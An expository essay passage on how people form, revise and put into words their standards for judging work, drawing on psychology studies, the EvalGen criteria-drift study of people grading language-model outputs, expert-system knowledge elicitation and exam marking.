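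Some of this movement could arise even if choosing had no effect on what people like. Suppose a person likes one snack slightly more than another but underrates it the first time, so the two get the same rating. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and her next rating of it will probably be higher because the first was too low. Chen and Risen, who pointed this out in 2010, tested it by having people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still appeared to shift towards the eventual choice. Later studies found a larger shift when people chose between the two ratings, so choosing does seem to cause part of it.

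Lee and Holyoak found that people changed their view of how pleasant a snack was, but didn't measure whether they changed how much pleasure mattered to them. If the checker's judgments shifted in the same way, a draft would seem colder to her after she rejected it, much as students found a teacher's accent irritating because they disliked him. She would then truthfully report a coldness that her verdict had increased. But a shift of one to three points in a hundred matters only for borderline drafts, and it can't explain how a person comes to have a new criterion. To study that, researchers have to watch people judge unfamiliar material.

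### Categories that change as people label

Todd Kulesza and colleagues described such a change in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), which concerns people who label examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into categories. Someone who labels web pages as "about cooking" or "not about cooking" may start without difficulty and then reach a page that sells frying pans. Whatever she decides makes the category more definite, and may make it inconsistent with an earlier label. Kulesza and colleagues called this concept evolution. Their remedy was to let people sort doubtful items into groups and postpone the decision about each group until they had seen more items.

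On this view, a changed label is a normal part of the work. Someone who labels two similar pages differently may have labelled each correctly by the standard she had at the time, though a project manager would usually suspect carelessness. The classifier is trained on both labels, without any information about which one she would still defend.

### Nine people grading tweets

*Who Validates the Validators?* describes the same change in people who grade text written by a language model. The researchers built EvalGen, a program to help developers test such text automatically. A developer settles on a list of criteria, some suggested by a language model, and marks a sample of outputs "good" or "bad". Meanwhile, the program writes several possible tests for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for another language model, and keeps the ones that best match the developer's marks.

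Nine people who build products with language models tried the program in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. They had up to 40 minutes to use it while thinking aloud, and then a short interview. The researchers supplied 100 tweets and a prompt with instructions to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one did. Some stopped after ten grades, while others kept grading for up to ten minutes.

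The researchers saw participants' standards change in two ways and called this criteria drift. Participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. The paper lists the same five of the nine participants as doing both. People who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria still refined their criteria later, and people sometimes went back to change earlier grades.

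Two participants had a criterion that every item the model extracted should be a proper noun, such as the name of a person or company. At first they failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. This small change can greatly affect how many outputs pass. If four out of five extracted items were proper nouns, and errors fell at random, about 51% of outputs with three items would pass under "all" and about 90% under "most".

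All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted it to extract Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same test, which looked for the hash character. That matched what the second participant wanted but disagreed with the first one's grades. The researchers count this as drift because the first participant refined the criterion only after grading several outputs. It also shows that two people can state the same criterion but mean different standards by it, and not notice until they see a case on which the standards differ.

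Another participant, whom the paper doesn't list among the five, began to reconsider hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes wrote "#justdoit" and sometimes dropped the hash sign from a name, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Another participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier grades. The grades therefore made the criterion this person was using look steadier than it was. Verdicts can hide a change of standard as well as reveal one, particularly when people can look back at their earlier decisions.

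The paper goes further and argues that, because of criteria drift, nobody can fully settle the criteria for a model's outputs before people have judged some of them. A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can show that criteria sometimes change during grading, and perhaps that this is common among people in their position, but not that it must always happen. The participants were also the first nine suitable people to answer a Twitter post about the problem the researchers were studying, so they weren't a random sample.

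The task also made change more likely. Most participants were working on somebody else's prompt, with tweets they hadn't chosen, and nothing depended on the result. Someone who had spent a year extracting names from tweets would presumably have already decided how to treat hashtags. The researchers consider the objection that criteria might settle after an hour or two of grading, and reply that participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, so new outputs could always change those criteria again. That is plausible if the outputs keep being surprising. If they don't, a standard could be incomplete in principle and still cover everything the person will ever have to judge.

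Some criteria can be stated before anyone sees the outputs. For example, a developer can require a list of no more than 50 words and have a program count them. The participants preferred to use code for such checks. The paper's claim is most convincing for criteria such as "well-known", where a person has to see the model's outputs to discover how many things the word could mean.

### Four reasons for a changed verdict

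The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have formed a new standard, but a person can change a verdict for other reasons. For example, the checker might reject a draft on Monday and on Friday pass one that is no better.

She may have met a new kind of case in between, as she did with the apology, and extended her standard to cover it. She may have seen more clearly what she had wanted all along. The two participants, for example, might never have cared about one stray common noun, and might have written "all" because people tend to write rules that way. She may have lowered her expectations after reading a hundred mediocre drafts. Or her verdicts on borderline cases may vary, as anyone's do.

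What the manager should do depends on which explanation is right. If the checker has extended her standard, the manager needs the new clause. If she now sees her standard more clearly, the manager should use the later rule and recheck the earlier verdicts. If her expectations have fallen, the earlier rule may be better, since the customers are no easier to please than before. If the difference was just noise, neither the rule nor the standard has changed, and a second opinion on doubtful drafts would help more than a new rule.

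Blind regrading can help tell them apart. After the checker has judged all 100 drafts, the manager mixes the first 40 with some new ones, removes any sign of her earlier verdicts, and asks her to judge the whole pile. If she doesn't know which drafts are old, she can't make herself look consistent. The EvalGen participants who went back to change grades were not regrading blind, because they could see the old grade and already had a new criterion in mind. The experiments on choice blindness showed that people easily forget their choices, so a gap of a week or two may be enough for her to forget hers.

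Noise should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Suppose she originally rejected 12 of the 40 drafts. If she now passes three of those 12 and rejects three she used to pass, she has probably not changed her standard. If she passes eight of the 12 and newly rejects only one draft, she has become more lenient. With nine reversals, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

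The manager has to include all 40 drafts for this to work. If she sends back only the 12 rejections, every reversal will be towards leniency, and the checker will seem to have softened even if the verdicts changed only by chance. Chen and Risen's point about the snacks applies here too. They compared people who made their choice before the second rating with people who made it afterwards. Similarly, the manager could ask some checkers to regrade after judging 60 more drafts, and others after spending the same time on other work. Any extra change in the first group would come from judging the drafts.

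A new kind of case should leave most of the old verdicts unchanged. The checker should reverse her verdict only on early drafts that contain the feature she has since learned to notice, such as an admission of fault in the twelfth draft that she missed the first time. If she also becomes more tolerant of vague delivery dates, the apologies can't be the reason.

Lowered expectations should make her more lenient towards many kinds of fault, and they should depend on what she has been reading. If a batch of excellent drafts makes her strict again, she is partly judging drafts against others she has read recently. A similar test for the EvalGen participants would have them grade a much better model's outputs for half an hour and then return to the old ones. If they went back to insisting on "all", the first model's mistakes had probably lowered their expectations. If they stayed with "most",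 they had more likely worked out what they wanted.

Telling a clearer view of an old standard from a newly formed one is harder. The best clue is her first set of verdicts. If the standard was already guiding her, the rule she writes at the end should fit those verdicts better than the rule she would have written after 40 drafts. If she formed the standard later, her final rule should fit the second set of verdicts well but fit the first set no better than the early rule does. She may also have started with a vague leaning that became a policy as she graded. Regrading would then give a result in between, and there may be no fact about whether she already had the standard or formed it along the way.

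The answer also affects how to read the studies of self-insight. Morris and colleagues asked people how much weight they gave each feature after they had made 100 choices between homes. By then, they may have settled on a policy that they did not have at the start. So people who form a standard while judging can report it accurately afterward. The manager should expect a more accurate answer to a question asked at the end of the pile than to one asked at the beginning, provided that the next pile is similar.

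### Cases first or criteria first

Blind regrading can show that a standard changed, but not whether the later version is better. The obvious test, checking which version gives the right verdicts on drafts, is circular, because the checker was supposed to use the standard to find out which verdicts are right.

Philosophers call this circle the problem of the criterion. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave its best-known modern treatment, which concerns knowledge in general. We seem to need a criterion to pick out the things we know, but we also seem to need examples of things we know to tell whether a criterion is good. Chisholm described three responses. A "methodist" starts with a criterion and accepts whatever verdicts follow. A "particularist" starts with clear cases and looks for a criterion that fits them. A sceptic concludes that nobody can start with either. Chisholm was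 a particularist, and he admitted that he couldn't defend this starting point without assuming what the others deny.

The EvalGen researchers describe a circle in which people need criteria to grade outputs but find those criteria by grading. This circle is easier to escape than Chisholm's because it concerns the order in which people do things, and they can start with a rough criterion, try it on ten outputs and improve it. Chisholm asked what would justify the result. After any number of rounds, someone can still ask why people should have revised the rule to fit their judgments of the cases instead of the reverse.

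One reply is that neither the rule nor the verdict should always take priority. Nelson Goodman proposed this for the rules of logic and scientific inference. John Rawls applied it to principles of justice and named the method reflective equilibrium. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and, where they conflict, revises whichever she is less willing to keep, until they fit together. When a draft that the checker passed breaks her rule, she changes the rule if she is sure the draft is fine, but changes her verdict if she passed the draft without much thought.

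This is a good description of how a careful person might improve a standard, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. The participants who disagreed about #Nike could each make their rules and verdicts fully consistent and still disagree. Somebody could also achieve consistency by excusing all of a poor model's faults. Rawls's method offers some protection against this, because he gave weight only to considered judgements, which people make when they are calm and informed and have no stake in the answer. The checker might therefore trust the verdicts from her first fresh hour more than those from the end of a long day.

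Reflective equilibrium also complicates the question of accuracy. Once the checker has changed some verdicts to suit her rule, her statement of the rule is more accurate partly because she changed the verdicts to fit it. That may not matter to a manager who only wants drafts judged consistently, but a test of the checker's self-knowledge has to use her original verdicts.

Courts face the same problem. In 1964, the US Supreme Court considered whether a film was obscene. Justice Potter Stewart declined to define the material he had in mind, but wrote that he knew it when he saw it, and that this film wasn't it. An EvalGen participant said much the same about bad outputs, and *Who Validates the Validators?* uses the comparison to suggest that criteria may never fully settle while new cases keep arriving.

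Stewart's remark doesn't favour this view over its rivals, though. A person who knows obscenity when he sees it might have a settled standard that he can't put into words, as Polanyi would say, or he might be deciding where the line falls with each film. To tell which, we would want to know whether he would have given the same verdict on the same film ten years earlier. The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, whom the paper quotes, defends Stewart but doesn't settle which explanation is right. He argues that a judgement can be subjective without being irrational, and that judges should feel able to say, "This is the best I can do now".

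A court's decisions, unlike the checker's, bind later ones. A judge who doubts an old ruling may have good reason to follow it anyway, since people have relied on it. The participant who twice marked acceptable outputs as bad treated two old grades the same way. The EvalGen paper calls this "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment", where alignment means the match between the program's tests and what the person wants. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the grades are for. Someone who wants to know what the participant now thinks is wrong should discard those two grades, but someone who has promised customers equal treatment might prefer to keep them.

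## Whether putting a standard into words changes the judgement

The shop's manager could ask the checker to write a reason beside every verdict. This would give the shop a useful record, but it might change how the checker judges. After writing that one reply promises too much, she may look harder for promises in the next and pay less attention to its tone.

If someone begins to follow a rule after writing it down, the rule can be mistaken for an accurate report of their original standard. The checker's rule about promises agreed with 81 of her first 100 verdicts. Suppose she writes it down and judges another 100 similar drafts, and the rule agrees with 93 of the new verdicts. She may have begun to follow the rule, passing 8 of the 12 drafts she would once have rejected for some other fault and rejecting 4 of the 7 promises she would once have excused. The manager might then conclude that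 the rule describes her original standard well, although both the rule and her new verdicts depart from it. To notice the change, the manager needs verdicts from before she wrote the rule, or from similar checkers who never wrote one.

All four views allow that putting a standard into words can change a person's judgement. Someone with a tacit standard may start judging by the faults she can name instead. If her standard is unfinished, she may settle on the version she writes down, and if she guesses at her reason, she may make later judgements that fit the guess. Ericsson and Simon expect a change only if she has to explain herself, not if she just says what she is thinking.

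### Describing a bank robber

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. When they later tried to pick him out of a photo lineup, those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify him. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

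Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, each of which registered its plans in advance, and published the results as *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Participants watched the original 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword, they looked at eight faces and either chose one or answered "not present".

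The organisers had meant to put the crossword before the description, as in the best-known of the 1990 experiments. After a laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the teams ran a second experiment in the intended order. The organisers decided on this before anyone had analysed the first round, so its results can't have influenced them. The table shows how much describing the robber changed the percentage of people who identified him.

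| | Describe at once, lineup after the delay | Describe after the delay, lineup at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiments | −22 points | −25 points |
| Replications | −4 points | −16 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the replications | −7 to −1 | −20 to −12 |
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |

In the second order, every laboratory found that describing the robber made people worse at identifying him. In the first order, the effect was detectable only when the organisers combined the results from all the laboratories.

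Swapping the tasks meant that people described the robber from an older memory and also saw the lineup sooner after describing him. Alogna and colleagues point out that these two possible causes of the harm have opposite implications for the police, because witnesses often give a description some time after the crime but rarely see a lineup straight after giving it. Similarly, if the harm comes from describing something from an old memory, the checker should explain each draft while she can still see it. If it comes from judging straight after describing, she should take a break between explaining one draft and judging the next.

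The lower scores may also partly reflect caution. Among people who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely than the others to say "not present" rather than pick an innocent face. The robber was in every lineup, so "not present" was always wrong, and a witness who became more reluctant to pick anyone would score worse even with an equally good memory. Lineups without the robber would help to separate caution from poorer memory.

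A memory of one face is not a standard. The nearest equivalent in the shop is the checker's overall impression that a reply is cold, which she might lose if she has to list the reply's features. Participants also had to do much more than report what they had noticed, because they were told to describe all the robber's facial features and to keep going for the full five minutes. Ericsson (2002) discusses verbal overshadowing in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, within the framework he had developed with Simon, in which turning a visual memory into words is an extra step.

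### Reasons for liking jams and posters

Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, extended the guessing view by arguing that people who come up with plausible reasons for a feeling may then adopt whatever opinion those reasons imply. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this on 49 students who tasted five strawberry jams. According to the video journal JoVE, trained tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

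*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader article from a book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives two reasons for caution. The students may have made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check. Most of them also tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any, so they had to rely on memory. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to show much.

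A more basic problem with using experts as the measure is that a student who loves the jam that came 44th isn't wrong about her own taste. The experiment shows that giving reasons changed people's ratings, but not that it made those ratings less accurate about what they really liked.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while going through a long list of attributes can make the options look more alike. A form with twelve boxes per draft could therefore change the checker's verdicts even if nobody asks her to explain them.

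In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the benchmark instead of experts' judgements. Before rating five posters, about half of the 43 women in the study wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Two of the posters were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". After the ratings, the experimenter unexpectedly let each woman take a poster home.

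Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The researchers phoned them about 25 days later to ask, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. On average, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied.

They had found about twice as many reasons to like each humorous poster as to dislike it, but only slightly more reasons to like each painting than to dislike it. Presumably it is easier to say what is good about a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope, than about a painting, such as a Monet. The opinions expressed in their reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with their later ratings.

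Newell and Shanks's worry about consistency applies less here. The experimenter had told the women that she wouldn't collect their reasons, and she threw the sheets in a bin before they rated anything. They posted their ratings through a slot in a box and chose their posters alone. They might still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves, but that would be a real influence on their judgement.

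Wilson and colleagues think the women went back to their usual way of seeing posters once they had forgotten their reasons. If so, this counts against the strongest version of the view that people construct preferences when asked, because there was an older preference to return to. But the women may instead have formed a new opinion each time they looked at their poster, in much the same way whenever nobody asked for reasons.

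The explanation doesn't fit all the data. It implies that women who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy with it as anyone else. But their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for those who took a painting without giving reasons, on a scale where 0 is roughly the average for everyone. These subgroups are small and the women sorted themselves into them, so we could easily misread the gap. It may be that analysing a poster makes people more critical of it even when they choose the same one.

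The researchers also compared women who had taken more art courses with those who had taken fewer. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 (dislike very much) to 9 (like very much).

| | Paintings, no reasons | Paintings, reasons | Humorous, no reasons | Humorous, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses | 7.39 | 5.56 | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More art courses | 6.25 | 6.50 | 4.17 | 4.97 |

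Giving reasons reversed the preference of the women with less training, but hardly changed the ratings of those with more. The researchers had information about training for only 35 women, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, however, people who knew little about politics also changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an expert's beliefs about a subject mostly favour the same conclusion, so whichever ones come to mind will support the opinion she already has.

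Later research on thinking too much has had mixed results. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis reported that deliberating made people's preferences less consistent. Dijksterhuis had also claimed that people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought. In one early experiment, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. That result seriously weakens the claim about distraction, but it concerns time spent thinking, and people can think about a car for several minutes without having to justify their choice.

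### Thinking aloud and explaining

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to make the tasks take longer.

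This is good support for Ericsson and Simon's distinction, although Ericsson had an obvious interest in the result. But an average effect of zero on performance means only that people got as many answers right as before, and they may still have given different answers. This matters to the manager because a checker who thinks aloud could catch three errors she would otherwise have missed and miss three she would have caught.

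Explaining also helps people learn. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 results from studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves as they studied or solved problems. On average, the prompts improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, that would move an average student ahead of about 71% of the class. However, some experiments have found that such prompts made no difference or did harm.

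These findings are consistent with the jam study. Someone who explains each step of a calculation may notice that she has skipped one, whereas liking a jam may involve no steps to check. In the shop, writing a reason could well help the checker catch a wrong refund date, because she has to look up the policy to write it. But if she catches more wrong dates when she explains herself, her explained verdicts no longer show how she judges when nobody asks for a reason.

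### Annotators who have to give reasons

Researchers often require people who judge AI outputs to give written reasons. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by people and by language models, and justified each choice in two or three sentences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which uses a similar comparison, cites earlier work that found such rationales make decisions more transparent and help with quality control.

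Quality control can hide the problem, however. In the first of these comparisons, general readers were flagged for possible exclusion if their explanations were generic or contradicted their choices. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also catch a careful reader who prefers one passage for its rhythm and finds it easier to say what is good about the other. If such readers are removed, reasons and choices match better in the remaining data than they do in people generally.

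Screening of this kind can remove a lot of data. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers labelled examples and wrote a short explanation for each label. The researchers rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions, often because the explanation wasn't meaningful. Most of those workers were probably careless, since the reported averages imply that rejected submissions took about 1 minute 40 seconds, compared with three minutes for approved ones. But the screening would also have removed anyone who judged well and explained badly.

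To learn whether writing reasons changes annotators' choices, researchers would have to randomly assign some annotators to choose without explaining, then compare the two groups' choices on the same outputs. It would also help to have both groups judge the outputs again a few weeks later without giving reasons. If the choices of those who had explained moved back towards the other group's, the result would closely resemble the one with the posters.

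In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators explain their decisions only after finishing the task, so that the explanations can't interfere with the judgements. But by then they may have forgotten what they noticed.

Reasons supplied by someone else can also change a judgement. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of various answers before and after reading a rationale written by a language model, and the rationales changed their ratings. An annotation tool that suggests a reason for the annotator to edit could therefore influence her verdict before she writes anything.

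### When a reason is likely to move a verdict

What probably matters most is whether a person can easily name what she is reacting to. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people like or dislike for a few obvious reasons that are probably the real ones. A wrong refund date is just as easy to name, but coldness is harder, as with the Monet. Giving a false reason doesn't affect the current verdict if that reason supports the same verdict. If the checker rejects a reply because of its stiff greeting but says she did so because it made a promise, the reply is still rejected. The false reason does harm if she then passes the next draft, which also has a stiff greeting, because it promises nothing.

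The order of the tasks also matters. The jam tasters and the women with the posters gave their reasons before their ratings, so the reasons could shape the ratings. If the checker must record a final verdict before giving her reason, the reason can't affect that verdict, though it may affect later ones. The manager could protect the later verdicts too by letting her judge the whole pile before asking for her reasons on a sample, with each draft in front of her again. She might then judge the draft afresh instead of remembering why she judged it as she did, so the manager should also ask for a new verdict and compare it with the old one.

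The wording of the request also matters. "What did you notice?" requires less explanation than "Why is this wrong?", and Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way explaining it does. The effect of explaining may not wear off with practice, since people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as those who did so once.

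There is less evidence on expertise, but it suggests that an experienced checker can explain her verdicts with less risk of changing them than a new employee can. Giving the new employee an expert's vocabulary may not help. *Diptych* (2026) describes an AI tool for comparing pieces of music. After using it, people wrote longer judgements with more technical terms, such as "transients" and "stereo width", but experts' support for those judgements did not increase correspondingly. A new employee with a glossary of faults could likewise write reasons that sound like an experienced checker's without reaching better verdicts.

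## Whether better questioning recovers what people leave out

The checker's sentence about promises applied to only 18 of the 30 drafts she had rejected, but the manager had asked her only one question. In the 1970s and 1980s, people who built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying the specialist's rules, needed far more than a sentence from the people they interviewed, and getting it was the slowest part of their work.

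### The interview problem in expert systems

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It applied several hundred rules, such as rules for inferring the likely bacteria from a laboratory stain and the shape of the cells. Edward Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, called acquiring such rules the bottleneck in building these programs. Peter Jackson's textbook on expert systems gives the usual yield as two to five rules a day, so 500 rules would take 100 to 250 working days.

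An engineer who knew no medicine had to learn some before interviewing specialists to build a medical program. Specialists tended to repeat textbook rules and leave out exceptions, which emerged only when the program gave a wrong answer about a patient. Correcting one rule could then make the program's answers wrong in other cases. *Human-Intensive Techniques* (Patel and Shortliffe, 2014) describes how interviewers also watch specialists at work and infer their knowledge from their actions.

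In the mid-1970s Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS that let doctors correct MYCIN themselves. A doctor who disagreed with a conclusion could trace it back to the rule responsible. When he added a rule, the program compared it with existing rules on the same subject. For example, if most of those rules mentioned how the organism had entered the body and his didn't, the program offered to add a clause about it. This could remind him of something he had forgotten, but it could also make his rule more like the other rules than his actual practice was.

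### Incidents, contrasts and small changes

Psychologists and engineers have tried to recover what people leave out of interviews by asking better questions. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly interviews and observation, for finding out what a skilled person notices and decides at each step of a job. In *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe, interviewers began with the goals of each step. They then asked narrower questions, such as how a doctor can tell by sight or feel that the blade is in the right position.

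In the shop, an interviewer might ask the checker what she looks at first, and she might say the delivery date. If the interviewer then asks what a new colleague would get wrong there, she might reply, "He'd look at the calendar instead of when the warehouse is open." She hadn't mentioned the warehouse before because she assumed everyone knew its hours.

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed with fire commanders in the 1980s, starts from one real incident. The interviewer hears the whole story, puts the events in order, and returns to each decision to ask what the person noticed and what other options she considered. If the checker describes a reply she almost sent last week, the interviewer might ask, "What stopped you?" She might answer that the customer had mentioned a funeral and the draft opened with "Great news!" If the interviewer then asks whether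 she would have sent the draft had the customer not mentioned a funeral, she might say yes.

Ericsson and Simon would approve of the first question because it concerns a particular occasion, but not of the second, which asks her to predict what she would have done. Still, the method can reveal more than common knowledge. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it with nurses who cared for premature babies, and the nurses described signs of infection that the medical literature of the time didn't list. The nurses can't have been repeating the textbook, but we would need patient records to show that the signs predict infection, and a study of the nurses' verdicts to show that they relied on those signs.

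Memorable incidents may also be a poor sample of ordinary work, so *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* asked anaesthesia staff about everyday situations instead of crises.

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955 to study how people see those around them. The interviewer shows the checker three drafts and asks how two of them are alike and unlike the third. She says, "These two talk to the customer, and that one talks to the file." Her answer becomes a scale, in her own words, on which she scores every draft from 1 to 5. After a dozen trios, the interviewer has a dozen scales and can see which ones separate the drafts she rejected from those she accepted. This comparison matters because the checker may readily sort drafts into long and short without ever rejecting one for its length.

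The interviewer can also change one thing in a draft and ask for a new verdict. If the checker rejects "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" but would send "We expect your parcel to arrive on Thursday", she objects to the certainty, not the date. She doesn't have to explain her verdicts, so she has no need to invent a reason. But someone has to guess which features to change, and ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 possible drafts.

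### What surgeons leave out

Supporters of cognitive task analysis often say that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a procedure freely. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, for example, states as a general fact that clinicians who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions. Much of the evidence for the 70% figure comes from a few very small studies of surgeons, by overlapping teams.

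| | Procedure | Surgeons describing it freely | Decisions omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues (2008) | Colonoscopy | 3 | 57%, 62% and 75% |
| Clark and colleagues (2012) | Shunt for an injured leg artery | 4 | Nearly 70% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) | Emergency airway through the neck | 3 | 73% |

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors. They asked each surgeon to think aloud and describe every step and decision, and afterwards to add anything left out. An investigator then went through the film with each surgeon and asked about their decisions. The researchers used these interviews to compile a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decisions. They counted an item as omitted if the surgeon hadn't described it while teaching.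 The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps but explained how to do only 50%.

An omission in this sense is a difference between two accounts that surgeons gave, so it doesn't show that the longer account describes how they decide. Because the list combined all three surgeons' interviews, a surgeon could be counted as omitting a decision that only a colleague makes. Some items, such as getting the patient's consent, were too obvious to need saying. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard and that only one person did the analysis.

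Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared four surgeons who described a procedure unaided with five who had instruments and visual aids and one who had a structured interview. They report that the interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods did. This figure is separate from the 70% of decisions omitted. Because only one surgeon was interviewed, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

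*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) has the best of the three designs. Three additional surgeons helped produce its list of 46 items, only five of which were decisions. Three surgeons taught, so the headline figure of 73% means about 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

In the same study's interviews, the surgeons described 20 of the 46 items on average before the interviewer prompted them and 31 afterwards. With prompting, they added 11 of the 26 items they had left out, or about 42%, but still omitted a third of the list. The gain is worthwhile but takes a lot of time to achieve. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours.

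Researchers can more easily establish whether the extra items help learners than whether they match the surgeons' thinking. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* found five studies that measured knowledge of a procedure after such training without a comparison group, and all five reported improvement. Trainees generally improve after any training, so better evidence comes from the two randomised trials that Sullivan and colleagues cite, both of which favoured the method. But helping trainees doesn't show that the items match the surgeons' thinking, since a good textbook also helps trainees without describing how any particular surgeon works.

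### Marking by criteria

Examiners were writing down their criteria long before anyone interviewed surgeons, and the marks they give show how well those criteria work. The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler argued that no preset list of criteria can be complete. In 1989 he distinguished manifest criteria, which a marker consciously attends to, from latent criteria, which stay in the background until something in a piece of work brings them forward. For example, a marker starts to consider taste only when she reads an essay in poor taste.

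In a 2009 paper on preset criteria, Sadler described a marker who scores an essay on each listed criterion, adds up the scores, and finds that the total doesn't match her impression of the whole. Often the reason is a quality that isn't on the list. Adding it helps with this essay, but another essay will have a different quality that the list lacks. A longer list also has more overlapping items, so markers count the same virtue twice. Sadler concluded that markers should judge the work as a whole and then give reasons.

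However, the mismatch doesn't show which mark is right. A marker's impression may reflect a quality left off the list, or something irrelevant such as handwriting. Students who were promised marks for argument and evidence can also fairly complain if the examiner marks them down for something else.

The criteria people state have some connection with the grades they give. In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues asked 53 readers from six professions to grade 300 student essays from 1 to 9, without giving them any criteria. The readers gave 94% of the essays at least seven different grades. The researchers grouped readers whose grades tended to agree and looked at what each group had written on the essays. The largest group commented mostly on ideas, and another on errors of grammar and spelling. The comments therefore reflected real differences in how the readers graded, although we can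 infer little from them about how much weight any single reader gave each criterion.

Sue Bloxham and colleagues (2016) used a form of repertory grid with 24 experienced university markers in four subjects. The markers differed in which qualities they noticed and how much weight they gave them. Some used criteria that weren't in the published scheme, and markers could mean different things by the same words.

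A common remedy is to give markers exemplars, which are pieces of already graded work. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and found that rubrics could make marking more reliable, especially if they were specific to the task and came with exemplars or training. An exemplar can convey what "too cold" means to someone who couldn't follow a definition. But it also has many other features, so a new colleague needs several exemplars, preferably including some that differ almost only in warmth.

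Even with published mark schemes and training, how often examiners agree depends heavily on the subject. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, estimated how often candidates receive the grade that a senior examiner's marking would give. The estimates ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. Some of that difference comes from the spacing of grade boundaries, since a small disagreement over marks changes more grades when the boundaries are close together.

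### Asking only which is better

Comparative judgement does away with criteria. A judge sees two essays and says which is better, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In a common modern version, the probability that essay A beats essay B depends on the difference between their qualities, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>)

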